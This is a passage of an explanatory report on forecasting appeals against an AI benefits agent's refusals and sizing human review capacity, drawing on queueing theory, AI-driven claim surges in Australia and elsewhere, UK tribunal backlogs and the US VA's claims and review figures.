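Many people don't know that they can contest a health insurer's refusal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a refusal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Marketplace enrollees were the least likely to believe they had this right, at 34%, compared with 58% of people in Medicare. One in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

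Others know of the right but find it too burdensome to use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a standard division of these burdens into three kinds: learning the rules, complying with them by gathering documents and meeting deadlines, and the psychological strain of dealing with an office repeatedly. In a simple model, people file when the benefit they expect outweighs these burdens. The model describes populations better than individuals, who may also decide not to file because of stigma. The burdens are heaviest for people who are poorer, less used to digital services or otherwise vulnerable.

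The benefits agency's 180 silent claimants therefore probably differ from the 120 who contest. They may include more people with little English or no internet connection, and if the agent also makes more mistakes in such cases, the contests will understate the agent's errors. The recheck of uncontested refusals should be large enough to give separate results for these groups.

### Whether AI-written appeals break the forecast

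A forecast based on past contest rates assumes that contesting a decision will stay as hard as it was. AI models now explain rules, draft appeals and assess a person's chances within minutes. If this help leads many people to contest decisions when they would once have given up, the forecast will be too low.

Australia's national tribunal for workplace disputes, the Fair Work Commission, received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). That was almost as many as in the whole of 2024–25, a record year with 44,075, and about 20% more per month. The Commission expected its total workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. Most of its cases are claims against employers rather than appeals against government decisions, but the applicants, who often have no lawyer, face similar hurdles.

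The growth in applications has been measured, but its cause is inferred. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reported that the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI is the main cause, and pointed to AI-generated language in the applications. *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, an article by the law firm HFW, considers a rival explanation, that reforms since 2022 gave the Commission more kinds of case. Hatcher answers that the growth came from the traditional kinds, such as unfair dismissal. The Commission also believes that changes in the labour market don't explain it.

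The Commission then commissioned research on its users. *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) reports that about 40% of the applicants surveyed had used AI to prepare or manage their case. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that preliminary findings presented to an Australian Senate committee put the share at 40% to 50%. But applicants who used AI might have applied without it.

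If applications grew by 70%, from 100 to 170, and 40% of the later applicants used AI, then 68 people used it. AI could explain most of the 70 extra applications if a little over half of these 68 people would not have applied without it. It could explain nearly all of them only if almost none of the 68 would have applied without it. This rough calculation assumes that workload grew in line with applications and that the survey represents all applicants. On these assumptions, Hatcher's word "principally" is plausible, but nobody has measured how many of the people who used AI would have applied without it.

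The research does support an explanation of how AI could increase applications. AI lowered the practical and emotional barriers that used to make people abandon an application, gave them a step-by-step guide to the procedure and an assessment of their prospects, and steered some who were ineligible for an unfair dismissal claim towards another type of claim. Since 20 October 2026, the Commission's guidance has required people to disclose their use of AI in documents they file. These disclosures should give something closer to a count of AI use than a survey estimate, though they still won't show who would not have applied without it.

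Other bodies have reported growth in cases with even less evidence about its cause. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) mentions similar patterns at Australia's financial complaints authority and New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Australia assigned judges 861 proceedings involving people without lawyers in 2025–26, up 80% from 477 a year earlier. The court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

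In the broadest survey, Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. Starting from 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, they found 84 cases that met their criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these, and reputable outside sources did so in the rest. Some German social courts, for example, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

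Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that these 84 cases can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. A case entered the collection only if somebody had already blamed AI, and some of the services had been growing before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The collection can also miss cases where people used AI to fill in short forms, because officials recognise AI more easily in long letters.

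Two of their findings still matter for a forecast. The 84 cases range from benefit applications to public comments, and the requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In the German courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. If contests change in the same way, a forecast of numbers alone would miss much of the extra work. The researchers also judge the risk to be highest where a successful request is worth money and difficult procedures have so far kept people away. Benefit appeals meet both conditions.

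### What easier appeals do for wrongly refused people

An increase in contested decisions is partly a good thing. The Fair Work Commission's research found that AI can improve access to justice, but it can also encourage weak cases and raise applicants' expectations with flattering or invented answers.

The formula can account for both effects. Suppose that AI help raises the contest rate among the invented agency's wrongly refused claimants from 40% to 60%, and among the correctly refused from 5% to 10%. The agency then receives 750 contests a week instead of 405. Sixty more people a week get money they were owed, and the number of silent errors falls from 180 to 120. The other 285 extra contests come from people the agent correctly refused, though some may still benefit from a proper explanation. The overturn rate falls from 30% to 24%, which a manager could mistake for an improvement in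 the agent.

An operator facing such numbers may prefer to make appeals harder. Governments responded with fees, access limits or similar obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. The researchers expect such obstacles to work, but mainly by deterring the people who already have the most trouble appealing. An operator could also use them to make a low forecast come true. The forecast should therefore rest on a fixed description of the appeal route, and the operator should have to redo the forecast if it later adds a fee or closes the online form.

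### Stating the forecast as a range

With this much uncertainty, a single figure such as 405 is useful for explaining the method but not for approving a launch. A better forecast gives a range, states the assumption behind each end, and adds a stress case for a shared fault.

The operator can derive the range for the error rate from its pilot. If staff recheck 400 randomly chosen refusals and find 20 wrong, the best estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%. The contest rate is harder to estimate, because claimants can't contest decisions in a pilot that sends them no letters. The agency has to start from its past appeals and widen the range for changes such as clearer notices and AI help. The following figures are again invented.

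| Case | Wrong refusals a week | Contest rate, wrong | Contest rate, correct | Contests a week | Wrong and uncontested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 (3%) | 30% | 3% | 229 | 126 |
| Central | 300 (5%) | 40% | 5% | 405 | 180 |
| High | 480 (8%) | 60% | 10% | 840 | 192 |
| Stress: high case plus a shared fault | 1,480 | 60% | 10% | 1,440 | 592 |

The stress case adds the payslip fault, with its 1,000 extra wrong refusals a week, to the high case. This produces 1,440 contests, more than three and a half times as many as the central case. Even that may be too low, because people whom the agent refused correctly could also appeal when they hear about the fault. The operator should also state how long such a fault could last before anyone noticed, since it would cause 3,000 extra wrong refusals in three weeks.

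A claimant may take weeks to open the letter, find help and file, so a low number of contests in the first two weeks is weak evidence that few decisions will be contested. The operator should count contests by the week of the original decision, separately for each type of decision, and compare them with the forecast only after the deadline for appealing has passed. If the agency expands the agent's use before then, it is relying on contest rates that it has not yet observed.

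## Calculating how many reviewers the contests need

The invented benefits agency expects 405 contests a week. Suppose a reviewer needs 2.5 hours per contest to read the file, check the wage records and write a decision. Suppose also that each reviewer has 30 hours a week for this work after meetings, leave and training. Each reviewer can then decide 12 contests a week. Since 405 ÷ 12 = 33.75, the agency needs at least 34 reviewers.

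Review capacity is the number of contests that qualified reviewers can properly decide in a given time, and utilisation is arriving work divided by that capacity. With 34 reviewers, the agency can decide 408 contests a week and its utilisation is 99%. With 38, it can decide 456 and its utilisation is 89%. Wu (2026), in an MIT lecture on queues, states the general rule that a queue with no length limit is stable only if utilisation is below 100%. At exactly 100%, the backlog still grows in the long run, because reviewers lose time in quiet weeks, when they can't work ahead on contests that haven't been filed.

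Wu notes that a queue with a maximum length is always stable, since nobody can join once it is full. An agency could therefore report a stable backlog only because it had closed its online form.

The 38 reviewers could handle only 51 more contests a week. They would lose that spare capacity if each contest took 19 minutes longer, perhaps because claimants used AI to write longer appeals. The forecast range from the previous section is also much wider than this margin.

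| Forecast | Contests a week | Fewest reviewers that keep utilisation below 100% | Utilisation with 38 reviewers | Weekly growth of the backlog with 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 229 | 20 | 50% | None |
| Central | 405 | 34 | 89% | None |
| High | 840 | 71 | 184% | 384 |
| Stress | 1,440 | 121 | 316% | 984 |

### From backlog to waiting time

Little's law connects the number of open cases to the time they take:

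backlog = throughput × average time in the system

Throughput is the number of cases completed in a week. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a wine lover who keeps about 160 bottles in her cellar and buys 96 a year. A bottle stays there for 160 ÷ 96 = 1.67 years on average, which she can calculate without recording when she drank any of them. In the same way, if the benefits agency decides 405 contests a week and has 1,215 open, a contest takes 1,215 ÷ 405 = 3 weeks on average.

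Little's law is true because each person in a queue adds to the number of people waiting and to the total time spent waiting at once. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives this explanation and shows that the law holds whatever order the cases are taken in, so it still works if urgent cases go first.

An outsider can use Little's law to check what an operator reports. Suppose the agency claims that it decides contests in three weeks on average, but it has 4,050 open contests and decides 405 a week. Dividing 4,050 by 405 gives an average of ten weeks, so the backlog may be growing, or the three-week average may cover only the contests that reviewers finished quickly.

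Little points out that the law measures what has already happened and doesn't forecast. It can also mislead when the backlog is changing. Little and Graves describe a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays for 50 weeks. But one in ten of the new dolls has a mauve hat, and customers almost never buy those. After five years, about half the stock has mauve hats and keeps getting older, while the other dolls sell in less than 50 weeks. An appeals office would have the same problem if its reviewers kept choosing the easy cases. Its backlog and throughput could both look steady while the hard cases waited for years, so it should also report the age of its oldest contests.

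### Six months of doubled contests

Now suppose contests double to 810 a week for 26 weeks, slightly below the high forecast. The 38 reviewers still decide 456 a week, so the backlog grows by 354 a week and reaches about 9,200. If reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, a claimant who files at the end of this period waits about 20 weeks (9,200 ÷ 456).

The agency's statistics would probably understate the wait. A claimant who gets a decision in week 26 filed in about week 15, when the queue was shorter, and has waited about 11 weeks. If the agency publishes the average wait for the cases it has just decided, it will report 11 weeks even though new claimants will wait 20.

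When the volume returns to 405 contests a week, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 51 a week. Clearing it takes 9,200 ÷ 51, or about 180 weeks, nearly three and a half years. About 94,000 people would file a contest between the start of the surge and the end of the backlog, and they would wait about ten weeks on average. About 73,000 of them would file after the volume had returned to normal.

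With 11 more reviewers, the agency could decide 588 contests a week and clear the backlog in about 50 weeks instead of 180. The agency would have needed 68 reviewers from the first week of the surge to prevent any backlog.

### Why forecast errors matter more than chance

The number of contests also varies by chance from week to week. If claimants file independently of one another, an average of 405 a week means that 95% of weeks bring between about 366 and 444. The 38 reviewers can handle up to 456 a week, which is enough for all of those weeks. In the rare week that brings more, they fall behind by a few cases and soon catch up.

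Chance matters even less in a larger system, because independent variations tend to cancel out. With 10,000 contests a week, the typical random variation is about 100, or 1%. A forecast that is 20% too low is 2,000 contests short every week, and these errors add up. The main danger for a large appeals system is therefore a long period in which more contests arrive than the operator planned for.

Managers of call centres and similar services often use a staffing rule designed for chance variation in workload. They start with the number of people the average workload would keep busy and add a margin proportional to the square root of that number. The benefits agency's workload would keep 33.75 reviewers busy. The square root of that is about 5.8, so a simple version of the rule gives 40 reviewers. That margin is 17% of the workload, which is too small to cover the high forecast, 107% above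 the central one.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, studied when the square-root rule fails. They found that whether chance or forecast error matters more depends on both the size of the workload and the uncertainty about the arrival rate. When forecast error matters more, the rule is not valid, but they found a simpler method "surprisingly accurate". That method comes from the problem of a newspaper seller who has to buy copies before knowing how many people will want one.

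An agency applying this method to appeals keeps adding reviewers until the next one is no longer worth the cost. If being one reviewer short does four times as much harm as a reviewer costs, the agency should stop when the chance of needing another falls to 25%. It therefore needs a probability for each part of its forecast range. It also needs to put a value on the harm that waiting does to claimants, because it will hire too few reviewers if it counts only its own costs.

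### Why a few long cases lengthen everyone's wait

Waiting also depends on how much review times vary. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930, gives the average wait for a single reviewer when cases arrive at random:

average wait before review = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here u is utilisation. The term u ÷ (1 − u) is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so waits rise steeply as spare capacity runs out. The variability of review times, v, is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 if every case takes equally long.

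Two reviewers each have their own queue and are 89% utilised. One spends 2.5 hours on every contest. The other spends one hour on 90% of contests and 16 hours on the remaining 10%, which also averages 2.5 hours. By the formula, claimants wait about 10 working hours for the first reviewer and about 42 for the second.

The difference arises because the 16-hour cases are only a tenth of the second reviewer's cases but take up 64% of her working time. A claimant who files while she is busy has therefore probably filed during a long case, and everyone who files before that case ends has to wait for it to finish.

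If all 38 reviewers take cases from one shared queue, the team works roughly like one reviewer who is 38 times as fast, and the waits fall to about 16 minutes and just over an hour. This is an approximation, because 38 people can't split one long case between them. Even the longer wait is far shorter than the 20 weeks that the doubled volume caused.

Long cases delay other cases more when few reviewers can do the work. If only one of the 38 reviewers is qualified to judge medical evidence, claimants with medical disputes queue for that one reviewer, however large the rest of the team is. The agency should therefore calculate utilisation separately for each kind of contest that needs a specialist. For small on-call teams, it can also use the Erlang C formula to calculate the probability that a case has to wait.

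### When AI help lengthens the queue

An agency short of reviewers might give them an AI model that drafts appeal decisions. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) modelled how this help affects a queue. In their model, the AI produces a draft using almost no human time, and a person checks it. The person misses some errors, which come back later as extra work for the same team.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes one hour on average without AI, and the times vary little. With AI, the check takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back and need more than two further hours on average. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while the variability, v in the formula above, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. They call this a "variance wedge" because tasks take less time on average, but the average wait can get longer.

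AI can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how busy the team is. At 50% utilisation without AI, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes, which rises to 42 minutes with AI. At 90%, the wait falls from about five hours to about three. AI lengthens the wait below 76% utilisation and shortens it above that, because the time saved matters more to a team with little time to spare. The benefits agency's office, at 89%, would therefore gain from a tool like the one in this example, as long as the estimate of returning work was right.

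That estimate is easy to get wrong. If 22% of tasks came back instead of 15%, the AI would save no human time. An operator can also make a tool look efficient by leaving out the work it sends elsewhere. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI appears artificially cheap when customers, auditors or other teams have to deal with uncaught errors. The benefits agent's apparent savings likewise depend on whether the agency subtracts the hours its appeals office spends on the agent's mistakes.

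Such a tool can also absorb only a limited amount of overload. In the same example, a team with 10% more work than it can handle would have to use AI for 61% of its tasks to keep the queue stable. With 18% more work, even using AI for every task would not be enough. When contests at the benefits agency doubled, its reviewers had 78% more work than they could handle.

The model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy. A reviewer who sees signs of how risky each draft is will check only those above some threshold of risk. Time spent on one draft delays all the cases behind it, so the sensible threshold rises with congestion. In one simulation, riskier drafts became more common, and the threshold rose from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the calmer setting but not in the busier one. The model assumes that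 reviewers correctly weigh delay against the risk of error, so the drop in checking doesn't depend on carelessness or fatigue.

These results come from a mathematical model with invented inputs, and Bartolucci and Vivo tested none of them in a real workplace. They treat the staff as one pooled team, although in practice senior reviewers are often the bottleneck. They suggest that an organisation should measure the average human time per case, how much that time varies, and how busy the team already is before it adopts such a tool. The variation is the hardest to measure because it depends on rare cases that may take months to come back, so a short pilot could miss them.

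### Deciding what to send to people

Many systems send only some decisions to people and let an AI make the rest. A common method is to give each case a risk score and escalate it (pass it to a person) if the score is above a fixed threshold. Two models show why a fixed threshold works badly when many cases are already waiting for human review.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media, where posts vastly outnumber reviewers. It cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Its rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the review is expected to prevent more harm than it causes by delaying other posts. The rule estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post that would go to a reviewer on a quiet morning might not on a busy afternoon.

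In a simulation where the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time, the rule's losses stayed close to those of an ideal benchmark, while five simpler methods did much worse. One of the five used the expected number of posts and the number of reviewers working, but not the actual queue.

Lykouris and Weng also found that such a system can fail to correct its mistakes, because the AI learns only from the posts that people review. In another simulation, one version sent people only the posts that seemed most valuable at the time. It never sent them one type of post, so it kept misjudging that type. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving some reviews for learning. The benefits agency's recheck of uncontested refusals serves a similar purpose.

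*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds the possibility that the AI becomes less reliable, for example because the cases have changed. Its threshold for sending a case to a person rises as the backlog grows, so fewer cases go to people. The threshold falls when the AI gets worse, so more cases go to people, but only if the added risk of AI errors outweighs the added congestion. A growing backlog and a worsening AI often occur together, because an AI that makes more mistakes also creates more work for reviewers.

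Wang and Rachev prove that no threshold works if the cases too risky to leave to the AI are, on their own, more than the reviewers can handle. The operator must then either let the queue grow without limit or break its own safety standard. They describe this boundary as a "Go/No-Go" test. An operator outside it has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, so review capacity caps the agent's volume.

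The paper's simulation supports the general idea but probably exaggerates the benefit. Severe errors fell from 41% with a fixed threshold to 4.7% with one that responded to the queue, and to 2.5% with one that also responded to the AI's reliability. But under the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 cases between them, so they were idle almost all the time, and a lower threshold would have caught more errors. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers handling 1.2 each could handle only 6.

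Both models apply to escalations more than to contests. An operator can choose to escalate fewer cases when its staff are busy, but it can't properly refuse to reconsider a claimant's case because many other people have appealed that month. In Wang and Rachev's terms, contests are work that people must do however long the queue is. If the same staff handle both, escalating less frees time for contests at first, but some of the uncaught errors will come back as new contests.

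### What the calculation leaves out

Both deferral models assume that human reviewers are always right, and the simple staffing calculation assumes that every contest needs one decision. In many appeal systems, a reviewer or tribunal can remand a case, or send it back for a new decision. If 10% of the benefits agency's decisions came back and each took another 2.5 hours, the weekly workload would rise from 405 to 450 decisions, including cases that came back more than once. Utilisation would rise from 89% to 99%. If a little over 11% came back, the 38 reviewers would fall behind permanently, even with no increase in new contests.

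Contests also arrive in bursts, for example after a shared fault such as the payslip error in the stress case. According to *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, real arrivals often vary more than the usual random model allows, and busy periods tend to persist. Bartolucci and Vivo note that bursts lengthen waits but don't change the requirement that utilisation stay below 100%. The 34-reviewer minimum therefore still applies, but the agency needs more spare capacity above it than the square-root rule suggests.

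None of these models accounts for staff turnover or training. Suppose that 20% of the 38 reviewers leave each year and that it takes six months to hire and train each replacement. On average, almost four of the 38 positions would then be vacant or held by trainees who cannot yet decide cases. Capacity would fall to about 410 contests a week and utilisation would reach 99%, even though the agency still budgeted for 38 reviewers. The agency should count trained people who are available to decide cases, not positions.

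Training time also limits how quickly an agency can respond to a surge. Suppose the benefits agency notices the doubled volume after four weeks and immediately recruits 30 more people, who need 26 weeks of training before they can decide cases alone. They start deciding cases in week 30, when the surge is over and about 9,000 contests are waiting. The enlarged team clears these in about 22 weeks, far sooner than the original 38 reviewers could. But the new reviewers start too late to prevent any of the backlog, and once it is gone the agency has twice as many reviewers as it needs.

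Long waits change what claimants do. Some will phone repeatedly or file the same contest again, which adds work. Others will give up, which shrinks the backlog without anyone deciding their cases. An agency that counts these withdrawals as completed contests will overestimate its capacity, most of all when the queue is longest.

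## What benefit appeals backlogs show

Public agencies have many times received appeals faster than reviewers could decide them, mostly before anyone used AI to decide cases. Examples include UK tribunals and the US veterans' benefits, Medicare and Social Security programs. When this happened, people waited longer, reviewers spent less time on each case, or the government made it harder to appeal.

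### Record backlogs in UK tribunals

People in the UK who dispute a public body's decision about benefits, asylum or support for a disabled child can usually appeal to a tribunal, which is cheaper and less formal than a court. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (July 2026), tribunals had nearly 330,000 of these appeals open in early 2026, compared with 313,000 at the previous peak in 2013. A social security appeal took 35 weeks on average, up from 18 in early 2013, and an immigration or asylum appeal took 61 weeks, up from 23. These averages cover finished cases, so people who join a growing queue today can expect to wait longer.

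The main cause of the backlog's recent growth was a rise in the number of appeals. Tribunals have also become slower. In social security and in immigration and asylum, they decide about half as many cases per sitting day (a day on which a tribunal hears cases) as in the early 2010s. But that number has been fairly flat since 2018–19, so it doesn't explain why the backlog started growing quickly in 2021.

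To find out why appeals rose, the Institute for Fiscal Studies broke the number into parts. For asylum, the formula is:

appeals = claims × decisions per claim × refusals per decision × appeals per refusal

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the contributions to the growth between 2016 and 2025 sum to 100% before rounding. More asylum claims contributed 69%, faster decision-making 35% and a greater readiness to appeal 6%, while a lower refusal rate subtracted 11%.

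About 56% of the growth in appeals about special educational needs since 2016–17 came from more requests for support, and 44% came from a greater readiness to appeal. Local authorities refused about 30% of requests throughout, but the number of appeals per 100 requests rose from 7.7 to 18.1. Nearly all of these appeals succeed, which may encourage other families to appeal and suggests that local authorities have learned little from the cases they lost.

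Decision-makers did not become much more likely to refuse people in either area, so an operator that forecasts contests from the refusal rate alone would have missed both increases.

The asylum case also shows how clearing a backlog of claims can create a backlog of appeals. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, slowed down in 2020, shortly before claims began to rise. In 2023 it started clearing the accumulated claims at an unprecedented pace. Suppose an office receives 20,000 claims a year and refuses half of them, and half of the people refused appeal, producing 5,000 appeals a year. If in one year the office also decides two years of old claims, it makes 60,000 decisions and produces 15,000 appeals, even though applications haven't increased and it hasn't become stricter. An agency that launches an AI agent to clear old applications should expect a similar surge in appeals, and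 it could arrive much sooner.

### How much capacity was missing

The Institute for Fiscal Studies also estimated what it would have taken to keep each backlog at its early 2021 level for the next four years. A tribunal could have done this by sitting on more days or deciding more cases per day.

| Tribunal | Extra capacity needed | As extra sitting days a year | Or as extra cases per sitting day |
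|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 13% | About 2,500 | 0.6 |
| Special educational needs | 21% | About 2,500 | 0.3 |
| Immigration and asylum | 35% | About 5,000 | 0.9 |

These shortages look small compared with the backlogs they produce. There are now more than six times as many open cases in special educational needs, and in immigration and asylum, as there were five years ago. The invented benefits agency receives 405 contests a week, so it would have a 13% shortage if its reviewers could decide only 358. Its backlog would grow by 47 a week, which might not worry anyone in the first month. After four years, the backlog would be nearly 9,800, and a new claimant would wait about 27 weeks.

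The estimates rely on hindsight, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra capacity might not have been feasible, since it would have required more judges, staff and buildings. The percentages are averages over a period when appeals were rising, so the shortage at the end was probably larger. They describe what would have stopped the backlogs from growing, not what it would take to clear them now.

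### Reducing a backlog by reducing appeals

The number of open tribunal appeals in the UK fell from 313,000 in 2013 to 140,000 in 2014, largely because the government removed some appeal rights and diverted other disputes away from the tribunals. Since 2013, most people who dispute a benefits decision have first had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again. A different official must complete this "mandatory reconsideration" before the claimant can appeal.

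The effect is clearest for personal independence payment, a disability benefit that accounts for about two-thirds of social security appeals. Applications rose by 9% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, but appeals fell by 8%, to about 87,000.

| Stage | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused applicants who ask for reconsideration | Just over 40% | Just over 30% |
| Share of reconsiderations that end in refusal | 66% | 74% |
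| Share of those refused again who appeal | 52% | 44% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 76% | 65% |

If everyone who asked for reconsideration had been able to appeal directly and had done so, tribunals would have received at least three times as many appeals. The Institute for Fiscal Studies treats this as an upper bound, since some people would not have appealed.

Reconsideration corrects some mistakes before they reach appeal, but the department now changes fewer decisions at this stage than it did in 2019–20, so the fall in appeals comes from people giving up. On the 2025–26 figures, of every 100 people who ask for reconsideration, about 26 get a different decision, 33 are refused and appeal, and 41 are refused and stop. About 21 of the 33 who appeal win. Those who stop probably have weaker cases on average, but if they would have won even a third as often as those who appeal, another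 nine people in every 100 are going without money they were owed.

An operator could pass a staffing test in the same way, by adding another step before cases reach its reviewers. A fair test would therefore count the people who drop out at each step and recheck a sample of their cases.

If filtering removes weaker cases, the tribunal hears a larger share of difficult ones, which may be one reason it now decides fewer cases per day. An operator that adds a filter can't assume its reviewers will keep their old pace.

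The government is again considering changes to the appeals themselves. The Home Office proposes to replace the immigration and asylum tribunal with independent adjudicators, and the Department for Education wants to settle more disputes before they reach a tribunal.

### Faster veterans' claims and more requests for review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates people for disabilities connected to their military service. It uses "backlog" for claims that have been pending for at least 125 days, so the term refers to slow decisions on claims, not to challenges to those decisions.

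The PACT Act of 2022 made millions more veterans eligible for benefits because of toxic exposures. Gallucci (2026), of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, told Congress that the claims backlog peaked at about 400,000 in January 2024. By August 2026 it was around 70,000, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*. The American Legion (2026) reported that the average claim took 78.6 days in May 2026, down from 141.5 in January 2025. But the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a senior employee reconsiders a decision on the same evidence, doubled after January 2025.

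The queue doubled even though the number of veterans asking for a review did not. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) gives VA figures of 217,781 higher-level reviews in fiscal year 2024 and 283,975 in 2025, an increase of 30%. Much smaller growth can double a queue if reviews keep arriving slightly faster than staff finish them. The VA still completed 97.8% of its 2025 reviews within 125 days.

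That measure covers only part of some veterans' wait. If the reviewer finds that the VA failed to gather evidence it should have, the VA opens a new claim with its own 125-day target. The VA inspector general's *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act* found that these veterans waited 196 days on average for both steps. The VA reports the steps separately, so it could meet both targets while a veteran waited 250 days.

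Officials and critics disagree about why reviews increased. The War Horse reported that Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that the share of decisions veterans appeal has stayed at about 11%. By that account, appeals grew because the VA made more decisions. But NOTUS obtained internal data showing that the VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal 2024, 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer, which implies that it did not grant about 39,000 more claims.

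The VA responds that its 60% approval rate is "in line with the last 10 years", according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*. The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?* (2026) reports that the VA also says the remaining cases are more complex. The figures are consistent, because a 39% denial rate leaves about 60% approved, but the two sides disagree on whether 2024 is a fair year to compare with. More denials mean more work for reviewers, even if every denial is correct.

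### How accurate the faster decisions are

The VA's own checks found that it decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly in 2026, against a target of 98%. For whole claims, the figure was 83% or 84%. The gap would make sense if a typical claim contains about three issues, because a mistake on any one of them puts an error in the whole claim. The VA completed more than 3 million claims in fiscal 2025. At a 16% error rate, about 480,000 of those would contain at least one mistake, well above the number of higher-level reviews.

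Some of these mistakes result in overpayment. *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the inspector general found at least one error in each of 17,900 cases over a year. Few veterans are likely to contest an overpayment.

The inspector general's office also doubts the VA's measurements. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs its audits of benefits, told NOTUS that the benefits agency is so focused on production that "it's at the expense of quality". Her auditors find more errors than the VA does because they look for any departure from law or policy, while the VA's reviewers use a limited checklist. The VA replies that it checks a statistically valid random sample and that accuracy has improved. Both could be right, since accuracy may have improved only on the items the checklist covers.

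### Automation, quotas and staff cuts

The VA benefits claims backlog fell by about 11,000 a month both before and after the new administration took office in January 2025. It went from about 400,000 to 264,717 that month (Fox News, *Trump admin says VA benefits claims backlog below 100K for first time*), and then to about 70,000 by the summer of 2026. The quotas and staff cuts of 2025 therefore can't have started the decline.

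Hiring probably reduced the number of open claims. The VA had expected the PACT Act surge and added 7,300 claims processors, an increase of more than 50%, and the number of open claims fell as they finished training. But accuracy on individual issues also fell, from close to 97% in spring 2022 to 90% by the end of 2024, according to The War Horse. Some observers blame the time new employees took to learn the work. Accuracy recovered to 94% while the VA was losing staff. If the VA's figures are right, inexperience explains the drop better than pressure from quotas does.

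The VA has since lost 2,400 claims processors. It partly made up for the loss by raising compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Overtime adds capacity immediately because experienced staff work it, but Gallucci warned that the pace leads to burnout and can't last.

Quotas had their clearest effect further along, at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The VA now expects the board's top attorneys to draft four decisions a week instead of three. In a survey commissioned by their union, 97% of attorneys said the new quotas made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union opposes the quotas and the survey measured opinions, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors there were. One attorney gave NOTUS a more telling account, of colleagues who send a case back after finding one mistake, without looking for others. Sending a case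 back counts as a finished decision, but the case may have to return for each mistake they didn't look for.

Automation mainly helped with evidence. Paul Shute, a former VA official, told The War Horse that gathering and understanding evidence and issuing the decision took about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The VA's Automated Decision Support tool can save weeks by finding relevant records and summarising them for the employee who decides the claim.

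A faulty summary can still lead staff to make a wrong decision. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reported that the inspector general examined 60 blood pressure claims in 2023 and found faulty summaries in 37% of one batch of 30 and 57% of the other. Staff who relied on them made wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60 claims, although the VA had told them to search the evidence themselves. The VA then improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees still complain of mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

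The national totals can't separate these causes much further, because the VA changed its staffing, software and working hours within a few years. Comparing similar claims that employees decided with and without the tool would be more informative.

Human checks also failed where AI was not involved. In 2024 the VA inspector general received a complaint that a senior employee in Philadelphia was approving hundreds of decisions a day "blindly". Its report, *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands of Decisions* (2025), confirmed that the employee had wrongly authorised thousands. A capacity figure based on that employee's output would have been high despite these errors.

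### The audit of automated death benefits

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a VA system that can grant claims without an employee. The claims are for monthly payments to the families of veterans who died from service-connected causes. The system reads data from scanned documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules, and can then authorise the payment and send the letter. If it can't grant a claim, an employee takes over, so the software never denies one.

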